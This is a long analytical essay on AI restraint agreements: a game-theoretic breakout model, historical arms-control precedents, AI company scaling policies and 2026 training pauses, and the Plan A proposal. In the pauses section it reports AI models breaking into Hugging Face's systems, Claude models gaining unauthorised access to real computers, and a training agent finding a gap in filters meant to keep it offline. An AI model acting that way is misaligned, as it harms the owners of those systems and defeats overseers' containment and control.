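| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last sustainable month |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
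| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never |

China's position in this table depends on how much of its computing power it could use in secret. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By the rule that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, China could work about 37 percent as fast as the United States if it used all of it. The pause would then fail between month 2.5 and month 8.

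A hidden project would be much smaller. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China deal, cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing power. That would give it about 8 percent of the American research speed, less than in the main example, so the pause could last longer. The length of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can check what happens inside known data centres. If they can, a country that cheats can use only the chips it can hide.

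If the two countries are equally capable, a country that breaks out is ahead immediately, and monitoring cannot deter it. An agreement is possible only if the country that cheats needs a larger lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of six months of progress is enough, the pause never works. If the country needs a nine-month lead, the pause lasts until month 5.7, and if it needs a 12-month lead, until month 12.4.

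The leader can cheat too, and in the main example the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The agreement also ends early if the leader expects to do better in an open race and end up with 55 percent of the control instead of half. The model divides control in the same way under mutual restraint, so the follower then has less to gain from the agreement, and the pause fails after month 10.8.

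### A race too dangerous to threaten

The probabilities of catastrophe in these payoffs are much lower than in the scenario behind the model. In that scenario, an open race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 36-month pause in which both countries continue safety research reduces the chance to 2.3 percent.

With numbers like these, the agreement can't work at first because the leader wouldn't carry out its threat. If a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to each country, and holding back is worth at least that much. The leader would do better to let a cheating follower win than to race, so catching the follower would achieve nothing. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the shrinking window ends the agreement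 at month 10.4. The two countries can therefore sustain restraint for only about four months, and they would first have to get through six months without an effective threat.

A safer technology doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of the scenario's 75 percent, the threat to race is credible from the first day. But the countries also gain less by avoiding a race, so they are willing to pay less for monitoring, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. At half the monitoring cost, it lasts until month 5.3.

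In most of the earlier models, greater danger makes restraint easier because it makes cheating less rewarding. In Gan's variant, too much danger can also protect a country that cheats from retaliation. The 2.3 percent figure is also optimistic, since it applies only if the first country to finish ends the danger from both projects. In that case, a 24-month pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 79 percent if the second country continues its project.

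### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The 18.9-month figure therefore isn't a forecast. The conclusion that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it assumes only that computing power keeps growing and that more of it makes research faster.

Computing power has grown at close to the assumed rate. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Growth may slow somewhat, since the capacity of newly sold chips has doubled only every nine months since 2024. If growth in the total slowed to that rate, the agreement would end in month 25 instead of month 17, according to the simple catch-up formula.

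The link between computing power and progress also has some support. Computing power and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete have both grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model to derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, though they describe their experimental evidence as limited. Their model also rules out AI progress accelerating through better software alone. If that could happen, a secret project might catch up faster without more chips.

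A more doubtful assumption is that the leader loses something decisive as soon as the follower overtakes its frozen models. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but then it has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is worth attempting only if it can use a temporary lead, perhaps for cyberattacks. If victory depends on finishing first, a follower like this one has no reason to cheat, so the window doesn't matter.

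Even when monitoring is good enough, racing remains an equilibrium. A country that complies while its rival cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it doesn't. At the minimum level of monitoring, its average payoff is 0.73, compared with 1.0 for racing from the start. Two governments that each expect the other to cheat will therefore both cheat.

The model also treats each review date as a separate game in which mutual restraint is always worth 2.5. Governments that could foresee the agreement failing in month 19 might value it less in month 12 and abandon it sooner. Gan notes that repeated renewals could instead strengthen the agreement. False alarms, which the model also leaves out, would weaken it.

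The cost of monitoring covers only resources such as staff and equipment, not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, which occurs when a rival gains an advantage from what its inspectors learn. If we count that loss as an extra cost of each finding, it rules out an agreement from the start once it reaches about three quarters of the resource cost.

The resource cost may be lower than in the example, where monitoring uses up more than half of the agreement's benefit on the first day. The inspection hardware for a US-China deal would cost less than $10 billion at first, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. That is little compared with what governments believe is at stake in AI. But the hardware checks only the data centres that a country declares. If money is the smaller part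 of the cost of monitoring, cheaper equipment won't extend the agreement by much.

Secret breakouts may not be the main danger to a pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or forces the other side to act, at about 20 percent. It also cites a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent for the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

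Nobody appears to have published a reply to Gan's paper by early December 2026.

### Can the parties slow the clock?

Making an agreement more valuable can make it last longer. Gan proposes matched safety research, a term that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and lets inspectors verify it. Without this term, the follower learns about safety half as fast. In the simulation, matching lowers the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

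The same cut lowers the 10 percent risk in the payoffs to 6.8 percent and raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. A country that cheats successfully now gains only 0.6, and each side will spend up to 1.6 on monitoring. The countries therefore need a window of only 5.44 months, which extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. If the risk fell to 5 percent, the agreement would last until month 29.2. Inspecting the safety research will raise the cost of monitoring, but the term still helps if the increase is less than 27 percent.

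The term works only if governments believe that the research makes AI safer, because the model's payoffs represent the risks as governments see them. The model also assumes that safety research doesn't help anyone build stronger models. If a method for controlling AI also made it more capable, sharing that method could help the follower catch up sooner.

A more direct remedy would be to stop installing chips, since the follower's research would then no longer speed up during the pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* recommends continuing to install them, arguing that chips are easier to monitor and guard than algorithms, and that having more of them lets laboratories choose safer methods that use more computing power. It concedes that the extra chips are "dry tinder", which would make a race faster and more dangerous if the deal broke down. Extra chips also make inspection harder.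 To rule out a secret project with 10,000 chips, inspectors have to account for 99 percent of the world's chips if there are a million, but 99.9 percent if there are ten million.

The choice of doubling time matters most for long pauses. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, includes a five-year pause. By the simple formula, a follower near the end of those five years could catch up in less than a month if computing power had kept doubling every six months, or in about two and a half months if it had doubled every nine. With six-month doubling, monitoring would have to cost about an eighth as much as in the example, and a leader that needed a month to restart would have no time to respond. With nine-month doubling, monitoring would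 have to cost about a third as much as in the example.

The parties could also start with a longer window. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes basing a pause's limits on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The idea is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay recommends two to three years, because estimates of progress are so uncertain that the true figure might be only one year. Negotiators could reach that target by allowing more capable models and fewer chips, or the reverse.

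Gan's formula for evenly matched rivals gives an idea of how much this would help. If computing power doubles every six months, a window that starts at two years stays above 6.89 months until month 31, and one that starts at three years does so until month 46. To keep the window open longer, the parties would have to reduce the number of chips or lower the permitted capability level as the pause went on. The essay accepts that this could mean destroying existing models, and suggests starting with some of the strongest American ones, including GPT-6.

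## What happened to past restraint when the technology became decisive?

Gan's dates come from a model, but governments have also made real promises to do without weapons that later improved. None of these cases closely matches an AI agreement. In several, though, we know from later testimony what the other side was thinking, which parties to an agreement rarely know at the time.

### Bombs from balloons

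At the first Hague Peace Conference, in July 1899, delegates agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. An early draft had no time limit, but William Crozier, an army captain in the American delegation, persuaded the others to limit the ban to five years, which left them free to reconsider if aircraft improved. He argued that nobody could yet steer a balloon well enough to hit an important target, but that a better aircraft might one day decide a battle and so shorten a war.

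The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives 4 September 1905 as the date the ban ended. By then the Wright brothers had flown, and by the second Hague conference in 1907 Count Zeppelin's airships could stay up for hours. Delegates there drafted a new ban, to last until the end of a third conference. According to notes on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, progress in aviation had made many states more hesitant about a ban, especially the great powers. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States accepted it in full. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia didn't sign or didn't ratify, and Austria-Hungary signed but never ratified.

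Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and Germany bombed Liège from an airship in August 1914. Neither country had accepted the second ban, so neither broke a promise. The ban applied only to wars in which every country fighting had accepted it, so their refusal also freed Britain from it.

Temptation explains this case better than fear. The continental powers expected aircraft to be useful and lost nothing by refusing the ban, since no other cooperation depended on it. Britain had stayed out in 1899, when balloons seemed harmless, and joined in 1907, when aircraft were beginning to threaten an island that had relied on its navy. The great powers accepted a limit on targets more easily than a ban on the weapon, and the 1907 conference did agree that armies must not bombard undefended towns "by whatever means".

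### A pledge nobody offered

In September 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission then considered whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could obliterate 100 or more square miles, according to the commission's memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

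They disagreed about what to promise. Six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought building it wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that American atomic bombs would be about as effective as a Super in responding to a Soviet one.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting all nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They expected the pledge to work without inspectors. Nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test. If a country cheated, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs. In the breakout model's terms, the need for a test kept the chance of secret success low, and the atomic stockpile made being left behind bearable. Fermi told a government hearing in 1954 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it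 was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

President Harry Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950 without proposing any pledge of mutual restraint. His military chiefs had told him that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be intolerable. When he asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build it, they said yes, and he saw no choice but to proceed. In his public statement, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), he described the decision as part of his duty as commander in chief. He was acting defensively, though there was no agreement for him to break.

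The fear had some basis. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and carried on either way. This is strong evidence against the majority's unconditional promise, but weaker evidence against the mutual pledge, which depended less on Stalin's goodwill than on his inability to finish a bomb in secret.

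If Stalin had cheated, the United States might have started on the hydrogen bomb a few years late. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, reviewed the decision 25 years later in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged the committee's opposition basically correct. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb. That month it also tested an ordinary fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With bombs like that, it could have deterred a Soviet Union that had got ahead, though Truman couldn't have known this in 1950.

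Oppenheimer's view shifted after the breakthrough. Nobody had a workable hydrogen bomb design in 1949, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. Oppenheimer told the 1954 hearing that the new plan was "technically so sweet" that one could no longer argue about it. By 1951 Truman had also made his decision and the Korean War had begun, so the design may not have been the only reason Oppenheimer's view changed.

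### A moratorium with no treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each announced that it would stop, but they signed no agreement. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

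On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first bomb two days later. At the end of October it tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, so they were preparing while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

No breakthrough explains why the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing when it did, in 1961. It was well behind in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev was in a confrontation over Berlin, where the wall had gone up that August. A moratorium also becomes more tempting to break the longer it lasts. Laboratories on both sides had kept designing warheads, so they would learn more from a round of tests in the third year than in the first.

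The United States answered with an underground test within about two weeks but wasn't ready to start a series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. President John Kennedy explained that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. In Gan's model, a slow restart also makes a pause end sooner. In this case, the country that planned the breach had months to get ready, while its rival started preparing in earnest only after the breach.

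Some restraint returned after the moratorium collapsed. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. They have kept to it, but used underground tests to develop much better warheads.

### A treaty with a secret programme behind it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for weapons that were slow and unpredictable and that other countries might copy cheaply.

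The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositaries, but it expanded its own biological weapons programme. Biologists were then beginning to learn how to move genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the technique could produce new kinds of weapon, and around 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, to develop them. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

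A military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax in April 1979 and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western experts believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

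This is the clearest case of secret defection during a technical advance, but the cheating began at about the same time as the treaty, so the Soviet Union probably never meant to comply. Fear played some part, because Soviet officials found it hard to believe that the Americans had stopped. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff later wrote that US intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, which must have strengthened the suspicion.

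Detection was also very poor. If we count exposure as coming 14 years after the convention took effect in 1975, the chance of detection was roughly one in 14 per year. At that rate, compliance in the two-country example would require a discount factor of 0.93, compared with 0.5 under perfect detection.

The programme didn't make the Soviet Union dominant, or even noticeably stronger. Soviet leaders funded a large violation because the technology seemed promising and they ran little risk of being caught.

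### Limits that held

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the best counterexample. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two missile-defence sites each, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. A country that could stop its rival's missiles could attack without fear of retaliation, so an effective defence would have been decisive in almost the sense that matters for AI.

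The treaty came under strain in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless. The same year, American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a new reading of the treaty that would have let it test defences in space, but Congress refused to pay for the tests. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

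Neither country treated the other's conduct as a reason to abandon the treaty, and the technology helps explain why. An attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that researchers would need a decade or more to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could stop missiles. A national defence also needed huge radars that took years to build in full view of satellites. The treaty survived one president's hope of a breakthrough, but most experts never thought one was close, and the other side would have had years to respond.

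The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. President George W. Bush wanted a defence against small numbers of missiles from countries such as North Korea, and didn't expect it to stop a Russian attack. The treaty ended after thirty years because one party's needs had changed, even though no decisive weapon was expected soon.

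States also stopped a weapon that already worked. In October 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had offered a portable model for sale that year, and the US Army was about to start producing a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled the same month. No country is known to have made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal since, although the technology has kept improving and armies use lasers for many other things. But the temptation to cheat was small, because an army that can shoot a soldier gains little from being able to blind him.

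### Which cases do people remember?

This record is a poor sample because people remember promises that failed dramatically and forget the ones that governments quietly kept. Suppose countries agree on 100 limits, of which 30 fail and 70 hold. If historians write about every failure but only a quarter of the successes, a reader will find 30 failures and about 18 successes, and conclude that nearly two thirds of limits fail.

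Counting untested promises as successes would create the opposite bias, making restraint look stronger than it is. Governments find it easiest to renounce weapons they don't expect to need, as they did with balloons in 1899, and such promises may last for decades without anybody being tempted to break them.

Choosing better examples won't remove either bias, because the relevant question for AI is how often restraint survives once a party believes a decisive capability is close. Promises about useless weapons were never tested this way, and neither were promises that governments broke for unrelated reasons, such as Khrushchev's troubles over Berlin. The prospect of the hydrogen bomb did create that belief, but no agreement was in place.

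Whether restraint held can also affect how promising a technology looks in hindsight. Missile defence may seem unpromising today partly because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty discouraged the two superpowers from spending far more on it. If so, some successful cases of restraint were harder to achieve than they now appear.

### A company drops its promise to pause

AI companies offer a smaller-scale test of restraint. They compete to build the technology itself, and courts can do little to enforce their voluntary safety pledges. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set safeguards for each level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic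 "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that unilateral promise. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

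Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a separate announcement. Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Governments had also been slow to act. Finally, the company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND considers the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible".

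Anthropic had kept the easier part of its promise by introducing safeguards for the third of its danger levels in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. It gave up the harder part, which could have required a pause, before it ever did, and acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. This resembles a repeated game with a known last round, in which players stop cooperating early because they expect cooperation to fail at the end.

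According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some now think that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. We can't tell from the company's explanation how much of the decision came from fear of careless rivals and how much from commercial temptation, because a company with either motive could give the same reasons.

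Anthropic's new policy keeps two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. First, if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

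Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the worst corner-cutting. The second promise also makes restraint depend on evidence about other companies. If every company adopted the same rule, each might wait for proof of the others' safeguards, and they could all keep racing even though they would all prefer to be careful.

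Other companies have reserved a similar freedom. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

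Such clauses protect a careful company from being left behind, but they also mean that every company can loosen its rules once one of them is careless. If each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards in any year, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

### Two companies pause anyway

Six months after Anthropic changed its policy, both companies held back some of their training without any agreement to do so. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning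 (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent.

Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In June it had called for a global pause, as Axios noted in an earlier report. Then, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

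The two pauses probably overlapped, but neither company gave a full public account of its own until late in the month. A rival has no reason to reciprocate restraint it can't see. If the companies had been countries watching each other for signs of a sprint, each might have assumed the other was still training at full speed.

OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet. The company stopped that run, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*).

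These pauses are evidence against the idea that a company in a race will never stop first. OpenAI paused while its models were improving quickly and its competitors were free to continue. But it was responding to its own failures, which it had reason to fix whatever anybody else did. A company whose models break into other people's computers may do better by stopping for two weeks even if its rivals don't.

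The pauses were also short, and their price depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company stands completely still for two weeks. If research capacity doubles every three months, a rival that started level ends up with about 11 percent more. If it doubles every month, the rival ends up with 38 percent more. A company close to a breakthrough might therefore refuse a pause that it would accept today. (The real pauses covered only part of each company's work, so they cost less than this.)

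More than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

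### Playing out the race

Nobody has yet tested an AI restraint agreement, so researchers have tried acting one out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions, held over four years, of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Teams represent governments and AI companies. Each turn, they decide which research and policies to pursue, and they can negotiate or act in secret. Organisers decide how uncertain projects turn out.

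Players often reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile. Races made the simulated world less stable, and players were repeatedly tempted to steal rivals' technology. The organisers also saw sudden crises change the course of a game, and concluded that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These results come from the organisers' experience of running the games. The organisers didn't run a controlled comparison, for example by giving some groups good inspections and others none, so we can't tell which conditions made agreements last. The players also had much less to lose than real leaders, who might be more cautious. And the players knew the session would end in a few hours. As in the laboratory experiments with a fixed number of rounds, this gave them a reason to defect near the end that had nothing to do with AI.

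## Can loosening the terms in advance save an agreement?

A cartel can survive a boom by temporarily lowering its price, but only if its members can choose a price between the monopoly price and the one open competition would produce. Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can choose only between those two extremes. These firms have simpler rules to follow, but they cooperate less often and may be unable to cooperate at all.

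In the earlier example, two firms have a discount factor of 0.6, and at the monopoly price each earns 1 in a normal period and 5 in an equally likely boom. Charging the monopoly price in a boom doesn't work, because a firm that cheated would gain 5 and lose only 4.5 in future profit. If open competition is the only alternative, the firms compete in every boom because each expects the other to. They then earn nothing in booms, so their average future profit falls to 0.5 per period and the punishment for cheating falls to 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75. A firm can gain 1 by cheating in a normal period, so cooperation fails in normal times too.

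| Terms of the agreement | Profit per firm, normal / boom | Largest gain from cheating | Punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price always | 1 / 5 | 5 | 4.5 | Fails |
| Half the monopoly price always | 0.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | Fails |
| Monopoly price, but open competition in booms | 1 / 0 | 1 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Monopoly price, but 60 percent of it in booms | 1 / 3 | 3 | 3 | Holds |

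The firms need a price that falls in a boom and rises again afterwards. A permanently lower price doesn't help, because it reduces the punishment for cheating as much as the temptation to cheat. When the price falls only in booms, three quarters of the punishment is the loss of profits the firms expect from future booms.

If a treaty allowed two governments only to freeze AI development or to race, and both expected a race as soon as a breakthrough came close, they would have less to lose by racing now. Agreeing in advance on looser terms for that moment would give them some future cooperation to protect.

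### Tariffs that rise with trade

*A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1988; published in an economics journal in 1990) applied this idea to governments. In its model, two countries trade and reset their tariffs each period. A country that taxes its imports pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so foreigners pay part of the tax. Each country therefore has a reason to raise its tariff, but both lose if both do it. They keep tariffs low by threatening to return permanently to the tariffs each would choose on its own.

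The temptation to cheat grows with the volume of trade, because a tariff then falls on more goods. Let V be the volume under free trade, β (beta) a measure of how strongly demand responds to price, and ω (omega) the continuation value. A country that breaks free trade gains V²/6β, so twice as much trade means four times the temptation. The volume of trade varies independently from one period to the next, so ω is the same in a surge as in a quiet period. Free trade is therefore safe only up to a critical volume:

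V* = √(6βω)

Above V*, the countries keep the agreement and each charges a tariff of (V − V*)/2β, which is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose free trade is safe up to 40 units and a surge would raise it to 60. By Bagwell and Staiger's equations, the agreed tariffs would hold trade to 50 units, while a tariff war would cut it to 30.

The theory fits the low tariffs that industrial countries negotiated after the Second World War and the special limits they placed on surging imports. But industries hurt by a surge also lobby for protection, which could produce the same pattern even if no government was trying to save an agreement.

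An escape clause lets a government temporarily depart from an agreement's rules. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using them carries a penalty. Suppose a government would lose 10 if an agreement ended. In most years it would gain 1 from departing from the rules, but in an occasional year of intense political pressure it would gain 20. Without an escape clause, it breaks the agreement in the bad year. If it can take a one-year exemption with a penalty of 5, it does that instead and stays in the agreement. If the penalty were below 1, it would take an exemption every year, and if the penalty were above 10, it would still break the agreement in the bad year.

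The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows temporary "safeguard" tariffs when a surge in imports seriously harms an industry. They normally last up to four years, and never more than eight in a rich country. In March 2002 the United States used this clause to put tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in November 2003 that the conditions had not been met, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and President Bush lifted the tariffs in December. The United States had misused an escape clause, but the agreement survived because judges could rule against the misuse and the tariffs were easy to remove.

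### Bigger battleships

Governments have written similar clauses into arms treaties. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a naval treaty in London that limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the conference in January, so the three countries agreed in advance that the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan hadn't accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its new battleships. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them.

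The treaty's escalator clause let a member exceed the limit on ship size if a country outside the treaty built ships above it. The member could go as far as it thought its security required, but had to tell the other members how far it would go and why, and consult them on keeping the departure small.

In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. The three governments invoked the clause in March, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The United States designed its Iowa class to the new limit, while Britain said it would stop at 40,000 tons for the time being. Japan had begun building the Yamato, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

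The escalator clause let the three countries respond to Japan and still keep a common limit until war broke out in September 1939. But this was an easy test, because by 1938 they had little reason to fear one another. The limit never went back to 35,000 tons. The clause also did nothing about undetected cheating. Germany, which accepted similar limits in a 1937 agreement with Britain, was building the Bismarck at more than 41,000 tons while describing it as 35,000 tons.

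### A ceiling that both countries raise

The closest proposal for AI is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A is written as a scenario and estimates that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the limits would move. The United States and China first bring almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. In the early 2030s their companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the best human experts. They then use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. In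 the scenario they solve it by about 2040 and go on to superintelligence. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head.

The main reason for not planning an indefinite pause is that the agreement might collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the 2015 deal with Iran barely two years. An agreement with a 7 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 48 percent chance of lasting ten years but only an 11 percent chance of lasting thirty. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until a computer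 small enough for a university to own could train a dangerous model, and inspectors can't watch every university. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

The AI Futures Project takes seriously the option of a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it says that people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that stronger AI would help with safety. It expects that even a well-run halt could collapse within a decade or so. The risk of collapse is also an argument against Plan A, which has to last about as long and would leave the two countries with stronger AI and many more chips if it collapsed.

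One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the chip industry instead, so that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it if a halt broke down. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world where nobody else had advanced AI.

Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and few people involved expect it to happen. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that even if it did, the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

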